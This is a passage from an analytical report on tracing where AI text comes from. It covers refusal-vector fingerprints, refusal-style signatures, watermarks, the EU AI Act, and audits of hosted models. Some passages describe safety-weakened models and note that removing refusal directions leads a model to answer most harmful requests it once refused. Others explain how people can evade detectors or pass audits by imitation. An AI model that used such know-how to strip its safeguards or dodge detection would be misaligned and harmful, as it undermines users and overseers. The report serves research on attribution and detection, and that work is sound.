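They then subtracted one average from the other and divided the result by its own length, so that only its direction remained:

rℓ = (μℓ(harmful) − μℓ(harmless)) / ‖μℓ(harmful) − μℓ(harmless)‖

This is the refusal vector for one layer. To get a single vector for the whole model, they averaged over the middle 90% of the layers, which for Llama 3.1 8B means layers 2 to 31, and again divided by the length:

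f = average of rℓ over the selected layers

F = f / ‖f‖

Finally, they compared models A and B by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products:

similarity(A, B) = F(A) · F(B)

The similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and one layer's averages were (3, 5) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal vector (0.6, 0.8). A model with the vector (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 to this one, and one with (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0.

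### What the refusal vectors matched

Xu and Sheng tested popular modified models from the Hugging Face website. The table shows how similar these models were to their relatives, and how similar eight unrelated models were to each other.

| Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, stored less precisely | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Small set of trained weights added | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Further training | 0.68 to 0.93 |
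| Merged with other models | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Distilled (one model) | 0.57 |
| Safety deliberately weakened (two models) | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Pruned, meaning many weights removed (one model) | 0.30 |
| Unrelated models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The figures for the distilled and pruned models measure their similarity to a less precise copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.98 against the original.

In their main test, Xu and Sheng matched all 76 modified models to the correct family out of six. They used a shortened form of the vector, with 512 ones and zeros. The test covered only the four kinds of change in the top half of the table, and the true family was always among the candidates. To handle unknown models, they suggest rejecting any match with a similarity below 0.2. That threshold would have kept every relative in the table and rejected every unrelated model.

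The distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B on answers from R1, still had a refusal vector resembling those of other Llama models. The retrained Llama that avoids the same subjects as DeepSeek's models is larger but was made the same way. For models like these, comparing refusal vectors reveals which model's weights they started with, while their behaviour can reveal which model's answers they learned from.

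### Is this a signature of safety?

Xu and Sheng describe the refusal vector as a fingerprint that safety training creates. Unrelated models would probably score near zero on almost any similarity comparison, so the near-zero similarity of their refusal vectors is weak evidence that each developer taught refusal in its own way. Xu and Sheng don't consider this objection, which is an inference from their figures.

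In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular. For d dimensions, the average size of their cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, is about:

√(2 / (πd))

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.0125. The 28 pairs in Xu and Sheng's table of unrelated models average 0.0115, though the text of the paper puts the average below 0.01. The largest value in the table is 0.031, and the largest of 28 random pairs would typically be about 0.035. The refusal vectors of unrelated models are thus about as similar as random directions.

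One would expect this from how models learn. A model trained from scratch develops its own internal representations, so the 300th number in its activations has no fixed relation to the 300th number in another model's. Two unrelated models could refuse exactly the same requests in the same words and still have refusal directions with a similarity near zero. A modified model keeps most of its parent's weights and therefore most of its parent's representations, so its direction for almost any contrast, such as cooking questions versus sport questions, should resemble its parent's. Xu and Sheng's method may therefore be detecting shared weights, with refusal as one of many contrasts it could have used.

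Two other methods in their comparison support this reading. HuRef uses stable directions in a model's weights, and REEF compares activations from the middle layers. Neither depends on a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and both identified all 48 models correctly, as the refusal vectors did. Xu and Sheng accept that their method is no more accurate, but argue that it has a different advantage because a drop in similarity can reveal that someone has tampered with a model's safety.

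The two models with weakened safety are the best evidence for that claim, since their similarity fell to about 0.5. But the pruned model's similarity fell further, to 0.30, and the distilled model's was not much higher. Ordinary further training lowered one model's score to 0.68, so a low score could have causes other than tampering. Both weakened models came from Llama 3, while the original models that Xu and Sheng list include Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3. If they used 3.1 for the comparison, some of the drop may come from the difference between the two releases.

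Xu and Sheng also don't explain how they compared models whose activations differ in length. Cosine similarity requires two lists of equal length, but the seven original models have activations of five different lengths, from 2,048 numbers in Gemma 2B to 8,192 in Falcon 40B. These kinds of modification normally leave the length unchanged, so an investigator could have ruled out most of the wrong families just by checking the length.

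### Tracing descent without safety or weights

Someone who can only send questions to a hidden model can't use refusal vectors, because the method requires the model's weights. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces descent using only questions. The questions are nonsense strings, made from tokens that almost never appear together, and have nothing to do with safety.

Tsai and colleagues build each test question from random tokens, add tokens to which the original model assigns very low probabilities, and record the model's answer. A search program then replaces tokens in the question to make that answer as probable as possible, both for the original and for several modified versions. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers, it probably descends from the original. In tests on four model families, covering further training, compression and changes of system prompt, the method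 had success rates close to 100%.

The method works because further training mostly uses ordinary language, which gives a model little reason to change its response to nonsense. Tsai and colleagues measure that change as:

Δ = |log(probability of the answer after training) − log(probability before)|

The proof that Δ stays small covers only a single step of training and assumes that the effects of ordinary examples on the nonsense answer roughly cancel out. The test results are therefore better evidence that the fingerprints survive a full course of training than the proof is.

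### More than one refusal direction

A model can have more than one refusal vector. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated 11 for each of three models, using different kinds of request. Some requests were dangerous, while others were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a person. Within Google's Gemma 2 9B, the vectors typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 to one another, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

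Vectors from a single unmodified model can thus differ from each other as much as those of Xu and Sheng's weakened models differed from the original's. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Joad and colleagues used one layer and only 32 prompts of each kind. Even so, an investigator who tested two models with different sets of harmful prompts might mistake the effect of the prompts for evidence that someone had tampered with one of the models.

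The 11 vectors also have something in common. When Joad and colleagues removed the vector for a single kind of refusal from Gemma, it answered at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing a vector based on a mixture of all 11 kinds raised this to 81.1%. Xu and Sheng's large set of prompts probably captures much of this shared part, which may explain why 500 prompts gave almost the same vector as the full 10,000.

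Strengthening any one of the vectors made the models refuse more, but the style of refusal depended on the vector. One led a model to stress that it was not human, and others led it to mention illegality or harm. These features helped distinguish companies' models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, and here one set of weights could produce several of them.

Part of the refusal vector may predate safety training. Joad and colleagues cite research showing that base models already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions found in a finished model also work in its base model. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject, so the vector probably reflects differences in topic, such as weapons versus recipes, as well as refusal.

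### A control with no safety content

Researchers could test whether safety matters by repeating Xu and Sheng's experiment with other contrasts:

1. Use the same original and modified models, the same layers and the same number of prompts.
2. Replace the harmful and harmless prompts with two harmless groups, such as questions about cooking and questions about sport. Repeat this with several other pairs of subjects.
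3. Split one set of harmless prompts into two groups at random, and use the same split for every model.
4. Match the modified models to their families with each kind of vector, and compare the results with those for refusal.

The random split is the strictest control because the difference between its groups is meaningless. If it identified the families as well as refusal did, shared weights and identical prompts would be enough for the method to work.

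A separate comparison could show whether refusal vectors reveal tampering with a model's safety. Researchers would calculate the refusal and cooking vectors of models with weakened safety, then compare each vector with its counterpart from the exact release the model came from. If the refusal similarity fell to 0.5 while the cooking similarity stayed near 1, the refusal vector would contain information about safety that other directions lack. If both fell to 0.5, the drop would show only that someone had changed the weights.

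## How lasting is the signature, and can it be removed or imitated?

Shared weights can link two models long after their behaviour has diverged. Behaviour is less durable, because developers change how their models refuse between releases, and operators can change it with a few instructions.

### The disappearing apology

According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in between 0% and 4%. The table shows this change for two product lines.

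| Model | Year | Apology | No reason given | Other help offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 94% | 92% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 40% | 23% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3 | 2026 | 4% | 9% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 40% | 1% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0% | 8% | 56% |

Since both companies dropped apologies over the same period, an apology is better evidence of a model's age than of which company made it. It is evidence for GPT-4o over GPT-5.3 by about 24 to 1, but it doesn't help distinguish GPT-5 from Sonnet 3.7.

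Offers of other help are even more misleading, because they now point to the other vendor. An offer favours Sonnet 3.7 over GPT-4o by 19 to 1, but it favours GPT-5.3 over Sonnet 4.6 by about 1.5 to 1. Someone who applied the older rule to the newer models would be wrong slightly more often than right.

Not all other developers made the same change. Grok 4.20 still apologised in 25% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. If a refusal with an apology came from one of five equally likely models (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro), there would be a 64% chance that it came from Qwen and a 4% chance that it came from GPT-5.3. In 2024, many readers would have associated the same apology with ChatGPT.

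### How far policy explains the change

In 2025, starting with GPT-5, OpenAI began training its models to give safe completions instead of simply complying or refusing. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for the exact electrical set-up needed to light a firework. The older o3 model judged the request harmless and supplied the figures. GPT-5 declined to give them, explained why, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. So the new training changed both which requests the model refused and how it refused them.

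This policy fits the growth in reasons and offers of help, but it does not explain the loss of apologies well. GPT-5's reply about the firework begins with "Sorry", and the published reward does not penalise the word. Apologies also became less common in Anthropic's models, which OpenAI's policy did not govern. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* leaves open whether the companies intended the change or it was a side effect of other training.

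OpenAI has also discouraged another old giveaway, the reply that begins "I'm a large language model trained by OpenAI." The *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a sad user asks how the model is doing, and marks this opening as a violation for being neither natural nor empathetic. The example concerns casual conversation, not refusals, but a model trained this way should produce fewer of the phrases that exposed the Twitter bots.

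In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision removes much of the detailed style guidance and changes some default behaviour, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An investigator can therefore learn less from the Model Spec about how an OpenAI refusal should sound.

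It is too early to say whether the refusals will change. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The published measurements of refusal style all come from models that predate the revision.

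### What an old detector misses

GPT-5.3 refused 175 of the 200 test requests, more than the 157 GPT-4o refused. But a program that recognised refusals by their apologies would catch 94% of GPT-4o's refusals and only 4% of GPT-5.3's, so its count would falsely suggest that OpenAI's models had almost stopped refusing.

Researchers often use a longer list of phrases, which goes out of date more slowly but has the same weakness. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of several fixed openings, such as "sorry", "I cannot", "I can't" or "it is not appropriate". That list would catch the stock refusals of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but it would miss a reply in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* in which Claude Opus 4.6 began, "I'm not going to help with this." It would also miss refusals that start with an explanation,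 as 13% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Because the list includes "no" followed by a comma, it could also count an ordinary negative answer as a refusal.

This affects the study's finding that newer Llama and Qwen models refuse harmless requests less often than older ones. Some of the decline could be a change in wording that the list missed, and nobody checked the labels by hand. But most of it is probably real. On one task, the refusal rate fell from 87% for the larger Llama 2 model to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals usually begin with "I can't".

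Updating a detector requires new samples from the models, which may no longer be available. When *You Shouldn't Have Asked* repeated its collection after three months, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and both versions of GPT-5.3 were gone from the service it used. An investigator who receives a two-year-old text may have nothing to compare it with unless someone saved the model's answers at the time.

### Converging or just changing?

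The refusals of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become more alike. On the distance measure in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-4o is 28.5 percentage points from Sonnet 3.7, GPT-5 13.6 points from Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-5.3 7.8 points from Sonnet 4.6.

The paper stresses that the two companies' styles developed in different directions, but they also became more alike in one way. Anthropic's earliest model in the study already passed judgement on requests, and OpenAI's models later started doing so too. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models began to offer less help and OpenAI's began to offer more, until OpenAI's offered more than Anthropic's.

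xAI's Grok 4.20 belongs to the same cluster, at 7.8 points from GPT-5.3 and 6.8 from Opus 4.6. Three competing companies' models from 2026 therefore refuse more alike, by this measure, than the two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which are 8.7 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, is 20.6 points from GPT-5.3, mostly because it mentions being an AI and rarely offers help without giving it.

If this continues, the form of a refusal will become weaker evidence of the vendor, even for an investigator with up-to-date samples. But the measure records only whether a feature is present. Two models may both judge a request and offer help but use different words, and a classifier could still learn that difference. A shared form also doesn't mean shared limits, since models still differ enormously in which biology requests they refuse.

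### The same model in another role

A model's refusals also depend on the role it has been given. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 models with downloadable weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were harmless: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and rating how polite or how offensive a text is. In most prompts, the researchers asked how a particular person would answer, using one of 15 descriptions such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person".

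The table gives refusal rates for the offensiveness task. The figures without a persona come from subtracting the published increases.

| Model | With a persona | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Suppose an investigator had tested Qwen1.5 32B only without personas, and then saw a refusal from an application that ran the model with one. The model never refused such a request in the investigator's tests, so the refusal would seem to rule out Qwen1.5 32B, even though it is the correct answer.

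Refusal rates also varied with the persona. Averaged over all the models and the two more sensitive tasks, they ranged from 4.2% for "an able-bodied person" to 14.7% for "a Black person". Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues see this as a sign of bias in the models' safety training. Because of this variation, a reference sample used for attribution has to match the hidden application's persona closely, and an outsider usually doesn't know what that persona is.

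Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured statistically how much each factor changes the chance of a refusal. The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. This ranking is encouraging for identifying models by their refusals, but the two Llama 2 models refused far more than any others and probably account for much of the gap between model choice and the other factors.

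Although wording ranks low overall, it has large effects on some models, and these can run in opposite directions. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the time when it was free to answer in any form. Its average over three equally common answer formats was 17.3%, so it must have almost never refused when told to reply only with a label. The Llama 2 models did the opposite. The larger one refused 74.3% of the time when free to answer in any form, below its average of 87.4%, so requiring a label must have made it refuse more.

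The study tested small and medium-sized models that are now several generations old, and its personas were members of social groups. An operator is more likely to create a cheerful shop assistant with a name. The study shows that a role can change refusal rates by more than ten points, but we can't use it to predict the effect on a current commercial model.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec suggests which habits an operator can change. Unlike its fixed safety rules, many of its rules about tone and style can be overridden even by an implicit request. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If training works as intended, the wording of refusals should be among the easiest habits to change, and the refusal of the most dangerous requests among the hardest.

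Operators can still make a model refuse more, as Nova Pro did when given a cautious system prompt, but they have much less power to make a strict model comply. So when the operator's instructions are unknown, answering a dangerous request is stronger evidence that a model isn't strict than refusing one is that it isn't permissive.

### Removal and imitation

Safety habits are easier to remove than the rest of a model's style. Anyone can delete a refusal from a text before publishing it, which destroys the clearest evidence. The general style lasts better, since paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier by only about six percentage points once it had trained on paraphrases.

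Further training can have a larger effect. Training two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations removed about four-fifths of a classifier's advantage over guessing when telling them apart. Removing only a model's refusals does much less to hide it from LLMmap, and the refusal vectors of models with weakened safety could still be used to identify related models.

Deliberate imitation can hide a model's source and also make it look like a different one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that a service can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in the limited checks that customers can afford. However, their theory rules out perfect imitation through cheap retraining.

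Changes in the signature over time make it harder to imitate as well as to detect. Someone who forged a GPT-5.3 refusal by copying the best-known ChatGPT apology would be using a style that GPT-5.3 rarely uses. An investigator with dated samples could recognise the style as outdated, but the forger could avoid this mistake by copying a recent answer.

### Accidents and deception

Most people who use AI to write have no reason to study detectors, so they paste in an answer, perhaps change a few words, and leave whatever traces they don't notice. A motivated deceiver can respond to the method a detector's developers chose in advance, by running a text through any publicly available detector before releasing it and revising or discarding any version it flags.

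Tests on ordinary AI text are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector catches disguised text. Suppose that, of 1,000 AI-written texts, 900 come from people who did not try to disguise them and 100 from people who checked their work against the detector. If the detector flags 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, it catches 720 undisguised texts and 5 disguised ones. Anyone who examined only the flagged texts would think that disguise was very rare, but 95 of the 275 texts that passed (35%) would be disguised.

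A pass is also weaker evidence of human authorship if the alternative is an AI user who tested the text first rather than a careless one. If the detector passes 99% of human texts, a pass favours human authorship by about 5 to 1 over careless AI use, where 20% of texts pass (0.99/0.20). For AI texts that were tested first, 95% of which pass, the ratio is about 1.04 (0.99/0.95), which is practically no evidence.

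A positive result can also lose its value when somebody benefits from it. The ChatGPT refusals that bots tweeted were strong evidence of AI writing because the bots' operators had nothing to gain from posting them. But if one side in a dispute wants a text to look like the work of a particular company's model, it can easily insert a copied refusal. The investigator then has to estimate how likely that side was to plant it, and the text may not help with that.

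## What does this mean for proof of origin and for privacy?

A behavioural signature can justify a closer look at a text or a service, but it rarely proves where a text came from. How much proof people need depends on what they will do with the answer. A moderator deciding which accounts to examine can tolerate many false alarms, but a university needs stronger evidence before it expels a student.

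### What a positive result proves

The detector discussed earlier catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If an AI wrote 5% of 10,000 texts, the detector flags 450 of the 500 AI texts and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 83% of the flagged texts are AI-written. If an AI wrote only 1%, as in the earlier example of student essays, that figure falls to about 48%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, so judging how likely a flagged text is to be AI-written requires some idea of how common AI writing is among the texts being checked.

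A probability of 83% would satisfy "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil disputes, yet about one flagged writer in six would be innocent. Suppose a university wants to be 99% sure, and 5% of its essays are AI-written. The evidence then has to reach this likelihood ratio:

required likelihood ratio = target odds ÷ prior odds = (99/1) ÷ (5/95) = 1,881

A detector that catches 90% of AI texts reaches that level only if it wrongly flags no more than about one human text in 2,100. To show that it does, testers would need to run it on roughly 6,300 texts written by the kind of people it will be used on, without a single false alarm. The RAID benchmark, by comparison, ranks detectors at a setting where they wrongly flag one human text in 20.

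A flag can be convincing when combined with other evidence. If a student has no drafts and can't explain the essay, a panel might already put the probability of AI authorship at 30%. The same flag would raise it to about 97%. This works only if the other evidence is independent of the flag. A teacher's impression that an essay sounds like ChatGPT is not independent, because the impression and the flag are both based on the essay's style.

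Identifying the vendor is harder still, because a closed-set classifier assigns every text to a model on its list, even if another model wrote it. Suppose that five listed assistants, including ChatGPT, each wrote 16% of a collection of texts, and an unlisted model wrote the other 20%. Suppose also that the classifier labels the unlisted model's texts "ChatGPT" 82.8% of the time, as Sun and colleagues' classifier did with Grok's. If it is 97% accurate on the five listed assistants and spreads its errors evenly among them, ChatGPT wrote only about 48% of the texts labelled "ChatGPT".

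### Marks that a provider adds

Behaviour is only one way to trace a text. The main alternatives all need help from the company that provides the model.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What survives editing | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signature | Nobody, though the investigator needs samples from the candidate models | General style survives some paraphrasing, but one deletion removes a refusal | Copy a refusal or imitate a model's style |
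| Text watermark | The provider, which adds it and controls the key | It survives copying and light edits, but not a complete rewrite | Have the model translate a person's text |
| Signed metadata | The provider, and every program that later handles the file | Re-saving the file or taking a screenshot can remove it | Steal the signing key, or have the model process a person's file |
| Provider's logs | The provider, which stores its outputs and searches them | Exact copies are easy to find, and edited ones need a looser search | Ask the model to repeat a person's text |

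A text watermark uses the many points where a model could equally well choose either of two words. Normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's choice now depends on a secret key and the few words before it. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's words match the choices the key would have produced.

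A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a passage contains 100 such choices, each between two equally likely words. A person who has never seen the key will match it about 50 times. If an edited passage still matches it 70 times, the probability of getting at least that many matches by chance is about 1 in 25,000. In a passage with only ten choices, seven or more matches would happen by chance about one time in six. Claude's real watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, is more complex, but it also needs enough free choices to work, and computer code and factual passages contain fewer of them.

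Watermarks have a large advantage over behavioural detectors because human writers don't know the key, so a careful tester can work out how often their texts will match it by accident. A writer whose style happens to resemble Claude's is no more likely than anyone else to match the watermark, but is the kind of person a behavioural detector is most likely to mistake for an AI.

A watermark shows only that a model probably chose many of the words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. The risk seems small for proofreading because, as Anthropic points out, a few corrections leave the watermark almost nothing to attach to. The warning is right for translation. If a person writes a press release in German and Claude translates it,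 Claude chooses every English word, and the watermark can't show that the content came from a person.

The absence of a watermark proves even less. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that now carry text watermarks, but the mark may be unreliable for six of the older ones if a developer changes the sampling settings. Heavy editing can remove a watermark, and short passages may never have had a readable one. Each company also has its own key, so a test for Claude's watermark can't detect text from another company's model. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

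Signed metadata is a tamper-evident note attached to a file, recording that an AI system made or processed it. The signature is hard to forge, but the note is lost when someone copies the text out of the file. Logs can give the most direct answer, because a provider can search its stored outputs for the disputed text. They also reduce privacy the most, because the provider has to keep what its models wrote for people.

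Behavioural evidence remains useful where nobody has cooperated, because it can be applied to texts from before watermarking and to models whose developers refuse to mark their output. The operators of the Twitter botnet did not want to label their posts, but Yang and Menczer found the botnet through leaked refusals.

### Does the law rely on behaviour?

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make them detectable as AI-generated. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market a grace period that has just ended, on 2 December 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and that the Commission has confirmed the accompanying code of practice as adequate.

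Signing that code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's introductory web page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code itself (*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026) commits signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which is about 150 words according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Signatories must generally also add a signed label to files that can hold metadata.

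Under the code, signatories may offer "forensic detection" for content that has lost its marks, but they don't have to. This is detection that doesn't depend on an earlier mark, for instance by finding a signature intrinsic to AI text, so it includes the kind of evidence that behavioural signatures provide. The experts who drafted the code judged that such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, and allowed signatories to restrict the results to verified experts.

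Logging is optional too. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft required it "where necessary". Under the final version, a provider that keeps logs for this purpose must limit them to outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

Behaviour has a small role elsewhere in the Act. Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) lists writing and speech patterns among the factors that can make it obvious. But this exception applies only when almost no doubt remains, and providers can't use it for chatbots that vulnerable members of the public may encounter. A robotic manner is therefore a weak reason to leave out the notice. A hidden watermark isn't enough either, because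 the person in the chat can't see it. The provider must also design the system to disclose what it is when a user asks.

Other laws differ in how much room they leave for behavioural evidence. California's 2018 bot law forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into buying something or to influence their vote. A leaked refusal could help prove a violation, but the law doesn't prescribe a method of proof. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, come closer to relying on behaviour. When a post has no metadata label and its author has declared nothing, the platform must label it as suspected AI content if it detects other traces of AI generation. Those traces could include style, and "suspected" is appropriately cautious for such evidence.

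### Is a paid service running the model it advertises?

Businesses often pay a provider to run a particular model on its servers. They see only the model's answers, so the provider could save money by secretly running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a version with further training. An audit has to catch these swaps without accusing honest providers.

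The best-known audit, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compared answers from 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had released. It used a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source, and 11 of the 31 services failed.

The eleven companies weren't necessarily cheating. A provider may compress a model to serve it faster, or have an error in its software. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers choose their own sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Any of these choices can look like a different model in an audit that compares the service with a single reference set-up. So Gao and colleagues' result is good evidence that customers often get something other than the standard model, but much weaker evidence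 about why.

A dishonest provider can also swap models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* treats this as the most important case, because it saves money while leaving most answers untouched. If a provider used the substitute for a random 5% of requests, an auditor who asked LLMmap's eight questions would get the genuine model every time in about two audits out of three. The auditor would need about 60 requests for a 95% chance of receiving even one substituted answer, and would still have to recognise it among up to 59 genuine ones.

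False alarms are a problem here as well. The test based on one-word answers, for example, has an error rate of 7.3% in both directions. If only 5% of providers cheated, about 60% of those flagged by such a test would be honest. If a third of services deviated, as in Gao and colleagues' sample, about 86% of the flags would be correct.

Passing an audit doesn't prove that a provider is serving the model it claims to, since it can train a weak model to imitate a stronger one in the checks that customers can afford. Zhang and colleagues point out that an audit's method has to be public for others to trust it, but publishing it also helps dishonest providers prepare for it. Better statistics won't remove this difficulty. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also finds that audits based only on behaviour or style have limited robustness, and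 proposes examining the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show their users.

Buyers still have strong reasons to run these tests. A hospital may have spent months checking that one model summarises records safely, and those checks are little evidence that a substitute would do the same. The hospital can't inspect the provider's servers, so the answers it receives may be its only evidence of which model is running. If a test fails, the hospital should ask for the provider's settings and records before it accuses anyone of fraud.

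### People who use AI in private

Many people have lawful reasons to use AI without saying so. Someone might use it to write a letter in a second language, or to find words for a painful message to a relative. Even if the text says exactly what the sender means, the recipient might take it less seriously after learning that the sender used AI. Uuk summarises a Politico report in which Walter Pasquarelli, of the University of Cambridge, cites evidence that people engage much less with media after learning that an AI made it.

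The best argument for these users is that they can't consent to behavioural detection or opt out of it. Anyone who has a text can test it, including an employer searching through years of old emails. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Claude's users can't switch off the watermark on its newest models either. But the watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, and Anthropic currently offers the detector only to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude outputs. An ordinary employer can't use it to check an employee's emails, but can buy a behavioural detector.

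Testing a text can expose it to another company, because many detectors require people to upload it. Signatories of the code must delete submitted content immediately after checking it for marks. A company that sells behavioural detection but hasn't signed the code hasn't made that commitment.

Readers have a competing interest in knowing whether a text comes from a person. A patient who thinks a nurse has answered may trust the advice more, or disclose more, than if they knew it was a machine. For conversations like this, the European Commission requires the provider to give a clear notice and recommends repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health and financial advice. Such a notice protects the patient much better than guessing from the tone of the replies, and it doesn't require anyone to test private letters.

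Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires labels on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It treats text differently if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it. The labelling duty doesn't cover private messages, even if a detector could recognise them as AI-generated.

### Writers who did nothing wrong

Some groups could face more false accusations of using AI than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made very few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

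The likely reason is that several of these detectors looked for predictable wording. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose common words, which are easier for a language model to predict. When Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

Later work suggests that this bias isn't inevitable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the test, so they had a large, carefully chosen sample of GRE essays.

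The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues tested general detectors from 2023 on a small set of essays, while Jiang and colleagues trained theirs for one exam. A school can't infer from either study whether the detector it has bought is fair, and needs that detector's false positive rate for students like its own.

Even a low false positive rate adds up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of being falsely accused at least once. Real errors probably aren't independent, because they come from a person's style. A few students might then be accused repeatedly while most never are, and each new flag could look like confirmation of the last.

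An accused student also has trouble proving that they didn't use AI. A missing Claude watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the essay, as Anthropic acknowledges. Drafts and a document's editing history help, but not every honest writer keeps them.

Teachers and editors have a reasonable argument for using detectors. If nobody checks, students who do their own work compete with students who don't, and honest writers also lose when readers begin to suspect everybody. This argument justifies asking a student how they wrote an essay, but not penalizing them based on the detector's score alone, since that would shift the harm from some honest students to others, who are wrongly flagged.

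### Firms that keep their supplier secret

A company may not want competitors to know whose model its product runs on. Secrecy can protect a negotiated price or a design that took months to develop, and it makes attacks harder to prepare. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that running LLMmap without permission could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. They tested it only on applications they set up themselves, and said others should get explicit permission from an application's owner.

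That condition would make the tool nearly useless to a customer who suspects the owner of lying. The firm's claim to secrecy is strongest when it has promised nothing about the model. Once it advertises a particular model, the customer is only checking what the firm chose to say. European consumer law already prohibits misleading people about a product's main characteristics. The European Commission notes that a seller may also have to disclose the use of AI before a contract, but the guidelines don't extend this to a general duty to name the supplier.

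Security researchers may need to know which model an application uses to warn its owner about a flaw, but publishing the model's name could help attackers before the owner has fixed the flaw. Reporting the finding privately warns the owner without giving attackers that help.

### Blind comparisons

Public leaderboards often rank models by blind votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a user asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, to keep a company's reputation from influencing the result. This safeguard fails if voters can recognise the models.

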